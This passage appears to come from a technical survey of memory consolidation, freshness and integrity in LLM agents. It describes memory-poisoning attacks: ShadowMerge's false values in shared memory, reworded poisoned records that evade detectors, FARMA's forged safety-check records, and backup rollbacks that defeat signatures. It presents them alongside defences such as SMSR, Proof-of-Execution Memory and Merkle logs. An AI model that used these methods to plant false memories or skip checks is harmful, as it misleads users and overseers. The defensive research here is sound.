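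The researchers sent 400 statements in 200 pairs, with each pair giving two different values for one fact. The first check rejected 206 of the statements. The second check, which looks for contradictions, marked the older statement as outdated in all 90 pairs where both got through, but it can't compare statements that the first check has rejected. If the first check rejects "A release needs two reviewers" because it resembles the March rule, the store keeps the old rule and the second check finds no conflict.

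The figure of 206 overstates this problem. Most of the rejected statements had exactly the same content as an existing one, partly because the test generated repetitive text, and the researchers did not count rejected updates separately. Still, the flaw in the order of the checks is clear from the design. The researchers recommend comparing the values first, or relaxing the similarity check for statements that come with a labelled entity, relation and value.

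Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, propose testing each merge before applying it. After every eight questions, their system looks for groups of similar memories, and a language model writes a shorter replacement for each group. The system accepts the replacement only if it passes three tests:

- **No lost facts.** A smaller language model judges the replacement three times, with differently worded prompts, and must find it lossless at least twice.
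- **Enough of the original words.** At least 45% of the content words must survive, so that searches can still find the record.
- **A real saving.** The replacement must be at least 10% shorter than the originals combined.

The judges must approve a merge unanimously if the group includes a memory that has been especially useful for earlier answers. The second test checks how many content words remain, because a replacement can keep the meaning but lose the words people search for. In one case, a merge of some small talk received two approvals out of three, but the system rejected it because only 28% of the content words remained.

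The researchers tried this on ten long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. Another language model audited 100 accepted merges and found no lost facts, compared with 18 losses in 100 merges made without the tests. The researchers also checked 1,120 questions that were answerable from the store before merging. Merging made three of them unanswerable with the tests in place, and 24 without them. The tests therefore prevented most of the losses, but some still occurred even though the audit found none.

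The tested merges shrank the active store by only 1.42%, which the researchers attribute to LoCoMo's low repetition. A more aggressive method that also deleted memories saved 7.15%, but it lost information in 385 of 615 operations. The trade-off between storage and lost information could be better for an agent with many duplicates, but LoCoMo can't show whether it is.

MEMOIR's merge step also does little to keep facts current. The model is instructed to keep both statements when two records conflict, and the merged record takes the newest date. If the system merged the March rule with a copy from September, the result would look newer than the June rule. A separate step that retires old facts orders records by date, so it might then retire the June rule by mistake. Anand and colleagues say a full-scale test of this step is still to come, although they also credit it with preventing 82.9%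 of stale retrievals.

### Consolidation in commercial products

Several companies now offer background jobs that reorganise memories between sessions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes one for its managed agents. The job, still a research preview in November 2026, reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates and replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. The original store remains unchanged, so a developer can review the new one and discard it if it is wrong. This safeguard is useful because taking the latest value could bring back the one-reviewer rule if an agent had repeated it in a recent session.

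Mem0's feature has three operations:

- **Merge.** If a newer memory contains everything in an older one and more, searches hide the older one by default.
- **Supersede.** If a newer memory replaces an older fact, the system marks the older one, but searches still return it by default.
- **Synthesise.** A scheduled job writes summaries of related memories and lists their sources.

None of these operations deletes anything. The system decides whether to merge or supersede memories while it is extracting a new one, and it considers only the older memories it has retrieved at that point. Mem0's example of a hidden conflict is "lives in Tokyo", which stays active because the system didn't retrieve it when it stored "moved to Osaka". By this description, the new feature would miss that conflict too. It also doesn't change memories stored before it was turned on.

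OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes a background process that combines information from many ChatGPT conversations and updates it over time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went there in July 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, so the same trip could appear in a chat, a booking email and a saved memory.

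### How attackers can exploit deduplication

Simple deduplication should stop the crudest attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes this point about an earlier attack that needs an agent to store the same malicious text hundreds of times. An attacker could word each copy differently, which would defeat a hash of the text, but there is less evidence about whether it would defeat more flexible methods. In *MEMSAD* (2026), 80% to 100% of texts reworded with synonyms evaded a detector of poisoned memories. That detector looks for suspicious records, not copies, so the result is only suggestive for deduplication.

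Murshed measured how ordinary rewording, without an attacker, affects same-fact detection. When later statements were paraphrased instead of following a standard sentence pattern, the score with an embedding threshold fell from 0.887 to 0.829. The score with a perfect detector also fell, from 0.998 to 0.970, so the detector accounted for only about half of the first drop. An attacker who chose the wording to avoid a match would probably do more damage.

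An attacker might also try to make a false record absorb a true one. Suppose the store contains "A release needs two reviewers", and the attacker adds "A release needs two reviewers, except for releases by the platform team, which need none". A system with a merge rule like Mem0's might hide the true record because the false one contains everything in it and more. MEMOIR's judges might not help, because they check whether a merge has lost information, not whether the information was true. With a check like MemClaw's, the attacker could instead store a false rule first, so that the check blocks the correction for being too similar. None of these three sources reports a test of such an attack.

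Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack on Mem0's graph memory in *ShadowMerge*. The attacker has an ordinary account on a system whose memory several users share, and sends one message worded so that the system stores a false value under the same entity and relation as a true one. For example, if the memory says that nitric oxide is crucial to a drug's effect, the attacker adds that it is not. When another user later asked about the subject, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 93.8% of cases on average, 50.3 percentage points more than with the best earlier attack.

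In this attack, the true record remains in the store, and the search can return both it and the false one. The attack is therefore evidence that a false record can compete with a true one, not that it can absorb the true one. In a system such as MemStrata, the same message might retire the true value, removing it from the results completely. *ER-MIA* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in A-MEM, where an attacker could use the links between notes to hide genuine memories.

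*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes how malicious text can also enter memory during background consolidation, when an agent condenses a long session into a summary. The model can't reliably identify the source of each statement, so it may give the attacker's text the same weight as the user's. If every merged record includes a list of its sources, someone can at least trace the false part and remove it.

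*LEDGER* accepts an update to a fact only if the new source is at least as trusted as the source of the current value. This could stop an ordinary user from replacing the team lead's two-reviewer rule, but it would not stop a replay of the one-reviewer rule, which also came from the team lead.

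## Proving that a stored memory is still current

Like the trust comparison in *LEDGER*, most checks that protect stored data can let an outdated rule through. They prove where a record came from, when it was written or whether anyone has altered it, but not whether it is still current.

### What signatures, expiry dates and sequence numbers prove

A trusted component signs a record by computing a code from the record's content and a secret key. If someone alters the record without the key, the code no longer matches. When the code also covers the date, an attacker can't edit the March rule to make it look like a September one. But the unaltered March record still has a valid signature in September. If the agent saves the old rule again through the normal route, the copy gets a valid signature with a new date.

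An expiry date limits how long a stolen or outdated item stays usable. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) applies one to tokens that record a person's authorisation of an agent's task. A token lasts 24 hours by default and works only in the session it was issued for. An attacker can still replay it within that session until it expires, so Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes when the stakes are high.

A fixed lifetime suits permissions better than memories, which exist to be used in later sessions. Nobody knew in March when the one-reviewer rule would end. A 30-day lifetime would have removed the memory while the rule was still in force, and a one-year lifetime would have left it usable in September, after the rule had ended. *Always-On Agents* describes work that limits revoked permissions by the number of operations instead of by time, so that a fast agent can't do more damage than a slow one.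 A release agent might, for example, rely on a remembered rule for three releases before looking it up again, though it could still get all three wrong if the rule had changed.

A sequence number shows the order in which the store received its writes. Suppose the March rule was write 40 and the June rule was write 95. If a faulty queue delivers write 40 again, the store can reject it as already processed. But if the agent reads the March handbook page in September and saves the rule, it becomes write 120. The March rule is then the latest write, even though the team still follows the June rule.

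| Check | What it proves | Replay it stops | Replay it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who wrote the record, and that nobody has altered it | An old record with an edited date | The unaltered March rule |
| Expiry date | The record is within its set lifetime | Reuse after the date | Reuse before the date |
| Session binding | The item belongs to this session | Reuse in another session | Reuse in the same session |
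| Sequence number | The order of writes | The March write delivered again under its old number | The March rule saved again as a new write |

### What a hash-linked log adds

Signatures protect records one at a time, so they don't reveal whether someone has removed one. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, therefore combine them with a Merkle log, a list of entries that a single short code can summarise. The system hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains, called the root. For four entries with the hashes h₁ to h₄,

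root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

where H is the hash function. Changing, removing or reordering any entry changes the root.

The tree also allows short inclusion proofs. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the system supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The verifier computes h₃ from the entry, combines the three codes and compares the result with the root. The verifier doesn't need the other entries, and a proof for a log with a million entries requires only about 20 codes.

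In MemLineage, each entry's hash covers the record's ID and signature. The host, the program that runs the agent, fixes the log's root when it starts and saves a new checkpoint of the root after a set number of entries. The host deletes a record by adding a deletion marker with the record's ID and the reason. The original entry stays in the log, so nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed.

The March rule still has a valid inclusion proof after the team has deleted it, because the proof shows only that the log contains the record and doesn't cover later entries. When MemLineage retrieves a record, it verifies the signature, checks the inclusion proof against the latest root, looks up a trust label and adds that label to the text. The paper's list of retrieval steps doesn't include a search for deletion markers, although the software may handle them elsewhere.

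To prove that the March rule is the latest, a system would need evidence that no later entry replaces it. It could scan the rest of the log, or keep a second tree organised by fact, in which "number of reviewers a release needs" has exactly one active record. A proof from that tree would show which value is marked as current in the store, but it would still depend on detecting when two entries concern the same fact. If the June statement had received a different key, the system could prove that both rules were current.

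MemLineage addresses a different problem, untrusted text that returns as the agent's own summary. When the model writes a new memory, MemLineage records which memories were in the prompt and estimates how much each contributed. If an untrusted memory contributed enough, the system treats the new one as untrusted too and refuses sensitive actions that rely on it. In scripted tests of three attacks, signatures and the log stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. Under the default settings, an attacker could still succeed by getting the agent to save a summary without recording its source. The March rule would also pass the full system, because its source is the team lead.

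### When someone restores an old copy of the whole store

Suppose the store had 80 log entries when a technician backed it up in May. By September it has 120, including the June rule as entry 95. An attacker, or a technician repairing a fault, now restores the May backup. The agent then runs its checks:

- The March rule's signature is valid.
- Its inclusion proof matches the root, because the May root came back with the backup.
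- The sequence numbers run from 1 to 80 without a gap.
- The log contains no June rule and no deletion marker.

Every check passes because the restoration returned both the data and the evidence to their May state. Adding more signatures inside the store wouldn't help, since the restoration would return those to an earlier state too. The agent can detect the restoration only by comparing the store with something the restoration didn't change.

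One option is to keep the latest root on a separate server. After each write, the memory layer sends the server the new root and the number of entries. The server accepts them only with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new log begins with the whole of the old one. RFC 6962, the standard that MemLineage's log follows, defines these proofs. In September the server has the root for 120 entries but the restored store has only 80, which shows that the store is out of date.

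Another option is a hardware counter that can only go up. The memory layer raises it with every write and signs its value together with the root. After the restoration, the signed value in the store is 80, but the counter is at 120.

Comparing a memory against a separate root is useless if the same backup includes both. Ouyang and Hou assume that an attacker can't tamper with the root that the host fixes at start-up, but that assumption fails if the host reads the root from the restored disk. An attacker on the network could also replay a server's answer from May, but including a nonce in each request prevents this.

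Sending the root less often saves time but leaves the newest entries unprotected. If the memory layer sends it only after every 50 entries, the server's latest root in September covers 100 entries. Someone could then restore a copy with 110 entries without being noticed, and a rule change in entry 115 would disappear. Hardware counters can cause a false alarm after a crash. If the counter rises just before the crash and the store never saves the entry, an untampered store looks like an old copy.

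After the restoration is detected, the June rule is still missing. Someone has to recover the 40 missing entries, or the agent has to treat its remembered rules as unconfirmed. A matching root proves only that this is the newest version of the store. That version can still be out of date if something changed and nobody told the agent.

### Going back on purpose

Sometimes a user wants to restore an agent's memory to an older state, for instance after the agent has stored a series of mistakes. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory layer that makes this an ordinary operation. After each write, the layer saves a snapshot of the entire memory and a short description of what changed, and moves a pointer called HEAD to the newest version. When a user asks in plain language to undo something, the system searches these descriptions, chooses a version and moves HEAD back to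 it. From then on, the agent reads only from that version.

A rollback in ChronoMem differs from restoring a backup because a user asked for it and the later history still exists, so someone can inspect that history or return to it. But ChronoMem keeps HEAD, the event log and the snapshots in one database. Restoring an old copy of that database would also restore an old HEAD, so the pointer doesn't replace a root or counter kept outside the database.

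A deliberate rollback can also cause a replay. If the team returns to the May version to remove a false record from July, the June rule also disappears from active memory, and the agent goes back to asking for one reviewer. Su and colleagues test whether an agent behaves after a rollback as if it had never received the later information, which is the right goal when all of that information was wrong. If some of it was correct, someone should review the later changes and restore the valid ones. ChronoMem also doesn't undo actions outside the memory, such as a release the agent has already published.

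### Evidence that something changed

Yadav's proof about re-reads and reverts showed that a memory layer can't determine from values and their order alone whether an old value has really returned. It also needs evidence of who decided on the change, when it took effect and which record it replaced. This evidence might be called change provenance.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexLedger*, apply part of this idea to voice assistants that listen while they speak. These assistants hear half-finished sentences and remarks meant for other people, so they can't treat every new mention of a fact as a correction. The researchers' method, ACT-Mem, replaces a stored value only if the new statement concerns the same item, comes later in the conversation, and is classified as an update with a high enough score. The score is

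P(addressed to the assistant) × P(complete) × P(new fact or update) × confidence

where P is a probability estimated by a small model. If the team lead tells a colleague in the room about the old one-reviewer rule, the first factor might be 0.1. Even with 0.9 for each of the others, the score would be only 0.07. ACT-Mem keeps replaced values for audits but gives the speech model only active ones.

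The rule is sensible, but the results are weak. On 219 test conversations, ACT-Mem raised the share of correct answers about the latest value from 4.11% to 8.68%. One existing voice model reached 25.50% on the full benchmark without ACT-Mem. The method also judges a statement by its content and setting, so a recording of the March announcement, "From today, one reviewer is enough", would sound like a genuine update. To reject it, the system would need to recognise that it had already processed this decision.

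### Who may certify a change

Numbering each decision would solve that problem. The June rule would be decision 2, replacing decision 1. A real revert in October would be decision 3, replacing decision 2 and setting the number of reviewers back to one. The handbook page would still refer to decision 1, however often the agent read it. The remaining difficulty is deciding who may issue the numbers.

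An agent shouldn't confirm for itself that its memories are current, since text that it reads can influence what it writes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on disguised sources, gives a memory authority only through an event that the platform records, which must match the user and the action's target, risk level and scope. The memory's wording has no effect on its authority. *ClawMMU* (2026) treats memories that the model writes only as evidence until their owner approves them.

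ClawMMU also has a counter for each source. When the owner revokes a source, its counter rises and every memory derived from that source becomes invalid. If the team lead revoked the March message, a July summary based on it would also become invalid, provided the system had recorded the link between them.

The person or system responsible for a company rule is the natural one to certify that it is current. For example, the team lead could log in to the software that manages approvals and enter each decision there. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, lets information from an untrusted source guide an important action if two independent trusted sources confirm it. This protects well against an invented rule but less well against an outdated one, because two trusted systems can both still contain the March rule.

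### When to look up the live source

Before taking an action that is hard to undo, an agent is safest reading the relevant rule from the system that enforces it. For a release, this might mean reading the approval settings of the code repository. A remembered rule is good enough for drafting a checklist, where a mistake does little harm. In cases between these, whether to check the rule again depends on how often it changes and how long ago the agent last confirmed it.

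Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should trigger the look-up, because agents in Nakayashiki's experiment that could choose which sources to check usually checked others. The look-up should also happen as close to the action as possible, since the team could change the rule between the agent's check and the release. The tool that publishes the release can prevent this by checking the rule itself.

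If the live source is unavailable, or the agent can't tell which of two records is current, it should ask a person or wait. But an agent that often declines to act is of little use. The agent also needs to check the right live source. A handbook page is live in the sense that anyone can open it, but perhaps no one has updated it since March.

### Three defences against false memories

Three recent defences use signatures, origins and logs in different ways. They were built to stop false content, so their success rates don't measure protection against genuine old records, but their rules do show how each would treat such a record.

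*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) signs each memory's content, session and timestamp, and discards any memory without a valid signature. In tests with invented company policies, this defence cut the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. Attackers who used the agent normally still succeeded in 93–100% of cases, because the system signed their false memories like any others.

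A second component limits such memories by sampling. It retrieves 20 candidates, draws five at random and has the model answer from them. It does this five times, and a judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The most common label wins. One false memory among the 20 has a 1 in 4 chance of being in each draw, so the probability that it appears in at least three of the five is

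10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The upper limit rises to 40.2% with two false memories and 68.4% with three, so copies weaken this defence quickly.

The signature check accepts the unaltered March rule because it verifies the timestamp, but not whether the rule has since changed. Sampling would make a single copy of the March rule less likely to determine the answer. It would do the same to the June rule if the store contains only one copy, so many draws would include neither. The attack rate doesn't reveal this problem because "I don't know" counts as a successful defence. The judge would also need to know the current rule already to recognise the old one as wrong.

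**Origin-bound authority.** Louck labels each memory by the channel it arrived through, such as the user, a trusted tool or an outside web page. The label stays with the information when the agent summarises it or a tool repeats it. If an untrusted memory determines an important detail of an action, such as who receives a payment, the system requires two independent trusted confirmations or a new approval from the user.

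Across eight models, a direct attack succeeded 84% of the time without a defence, and attacks that disguised the origin succeeded 68% of the time. With origin labels, neither kind of attack succeeded, and the system still allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. However, Louck also found that 67% of attacks succeeded despite the labels when attackers controlled two independent trusted sources.

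The system would stop the March rule if the agent had found it on an outside web page and nothing trusted confirmed it, but it would accept the rule from the team lead's original message. When no untrusted memory is involved, the system allows the action immediately, without checking the information's age. User approvals are better protected because each one covers a specific action and works only once, but an action based on a trusted memory doesn't require one.

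*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) identifies the same gap within a single conversation. When a system shortens a long conversation to fit the model's prompt, a check of origin alone would accept a replayed message that the user really wrote. The paper's check requires all of the user's messages in their original order, so it also detects missing messages. This matters for the release rule because the March message misleads the agent only when the June message is absent or ignored. For a store covering many months, a log with a trusted latest root can provide similar evidence that nothing is missing.

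*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) defends against FARMA, the attack that plants forged records of completed safety checks. Trusted code keeps a separate log of the checks the agent has actually carried out. If the agent tries to skip a check because it remembers doing it, the system looks in the log for a matching entry about the same subject. If there is none, the agent has to perform the check.

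Reworded forgeries of this kind succeeded in at least 98% of trials with two GPT-4o models and in 44% with a smaller Llama model. Signatures made almost no difference, because the attacker wrote through an authorised component. The ledger stopped every attack, and in tests of legitimate work it never stopped the agent from skipping a check it was entitled to skip. Running every check regardless of memory was just as secure but saved no work.

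This defence stops some replays. A test result for version 4.1 can't justify skipping the tests for version 4.2, because the subject differs. But an entry never expires, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge. If someone changes the code of version 4.1 after the tests, the agent can still use the old entry to skip testing the changed code. Identifying the subject by a hash of the code would prevent this error. It wouldn't help with the release rule, because a ledger can prove that the team lead made an announcement in March but not that it still applies.

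Restoring an old copy of this ledger would do less harm than restoring an old memory store. The shorter chain would still look intact, but the missing entries would make the agent repeat checks it had already done. Restoring a memory store without the June rule, however, would lead to a release without enough approval.

| Defence | Evidence it uses | Genuine March rule from the team lead |
|---|---|---|
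| SMSR | A valid signature, then agreement between random samples | Passes the signature check; sampling makes both rules less likely to appear |
| Origin-bound authority | The channel through which information arrived | Passes |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | A ledger of completed checks | Outside its scope; it stops old check results only if the subject differs |

### What the checks cost

Most of the calculations are much faster than a call to a language model, which takes about a second or more. Verifying a signature in SMSR takes less than a microsecond, and Louck measured 1.3 microseconds for each decision about an action. MemLineage takes about 0.2 milliseconds to save a record and 0.7 milliseconds to check eight retrieved records. Creating an inclusion proof took about 18 times longer with 256 entries than with 16, so the tested software may become slow with a long log even though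 the proofs stay short. Proof-of-Execution Memory took 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 entries and 150 milliseconds with 100,000, because it verified the whole chain each time. None of these figures includes a request to an outside server for the latest root or the live rule.

SMSR's sampling makes ten model calls for each question instead of one. It also lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%, in a store that began with only ten memories. Sharma suggests changing the secret key every 30 to 90 days, but each change makes all earlier memories invalid. Automatically signing them again would keep the useful ones, but would also give the March rule a new signature.

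Checks can also remove information that the agent needs. Karunanidhi (2026) measured this in *Utility Under Attack* using Aegis, a memory layer that ranks records partly by source trust. Adding 360 false statements, about 1.2% of the store, reduced accuracy on 120 questions from 0.850 to 0.300. A filter that examined the text rejected none of the false statements.

Because Aegis adds a score for trust to one for similarity, an untrusted record still wins if its lead in similarity is greater than

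trust weight × difference in trust ÷ similarity weight

With the default settings, the limit is 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements repeated the wording of the questions and had a lead of 0.32, which is above the limit, so the defence had almost no effect and accuracy was 0.317. Increasing the trust weight and reducing the similarity weight raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 0.475.

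Karunanidhi then removed the attack and labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted, as it might be if the agent had found it on the web. With the stronger weights, the search returned none of that evidence for any question, and accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the search results can be untrusted, but hasn't tested this. No weight would help with the two release rules, because both came from the team lead and are equally trusted.

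Losses can be much harder to notice. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on ordinary conversations without any attack. In one, a language model decided whether to keep each retrieved memory without seeing the question or the original message. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, there was good reason to suspect only two.

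Accuracy nevertheless changed by +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8. The dropped memories may often have been unnecessary, or other memories may have contained the same information. This average is weak evidence that dropping a rule stored only once would be harmless. The four defences together used 4.5% more tokens. The provenance check added no tokens, but every message in the test came from the user, so it never had anything to reject.

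### The release rule with the checks combined

A team could combine these checks at each stage, from writing a memory to acting on it. The following design is an illustration, and no study has tested it as a whole. It assumes that the team lead records release rules as numbered decisions in the team's approval system.

**Writing**

1. In March, the team lead enters decision 1, which requires one reviewer. The memory layer confirms the source, signs the record, adds it to the log and sends the new root to a separate server.
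2. In June, the team lead enters decision 2, which requires two reviewers and replaces decision 1. The memory layer marks the March record as superseded and keeps it as history.
3. In September, the agent reads the old handbook page and tries to save its rule. Duplicate detection matches the page to decision 1. The memory layer adds the page to that record's list of sources but leaves the record superseded, because there is no new decision.

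**Retrieval**

4. An engineer asks the agent to publish a version that one colleague has approved. The memory layer compares its root with the one on the server. If someone has restored the May backup, the roots differ and the agent stops.
5. The search returns only active records. The memory layer verifies their signatures and inclusion proofs, and a retrieval-time guard looks for contradictions that the marks have missed.
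6. The model reads decision 2 with its date. It doesn't see decision 1 unless the question is about the past.

**Action**

7. The publishing tool reads the current rule from the approval system and counts the approvals for this exact version of the code. It finds one where the rule requires two, so it refuses, even if the model has misread the rule.
8. After a second colleague approves, the tool publishes the version. It marks the approvals as used, as single-use tickets do, so a retry can't publish again. If it can't reach the approval system, it waits.

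In October the team returns to one reviewer, and the team lead enters decision 3. Its text is the same as in March, but the decision is new, so the memory layer accepts it and marks decision 2 as superseded. The next release needs only one approval.

The design fails if the team agrees on a change in a meeting and nobody records it. If that had happened in June, the March rule would have passed every check, including the one against the live source, and the tool would have published the version with only one approval.
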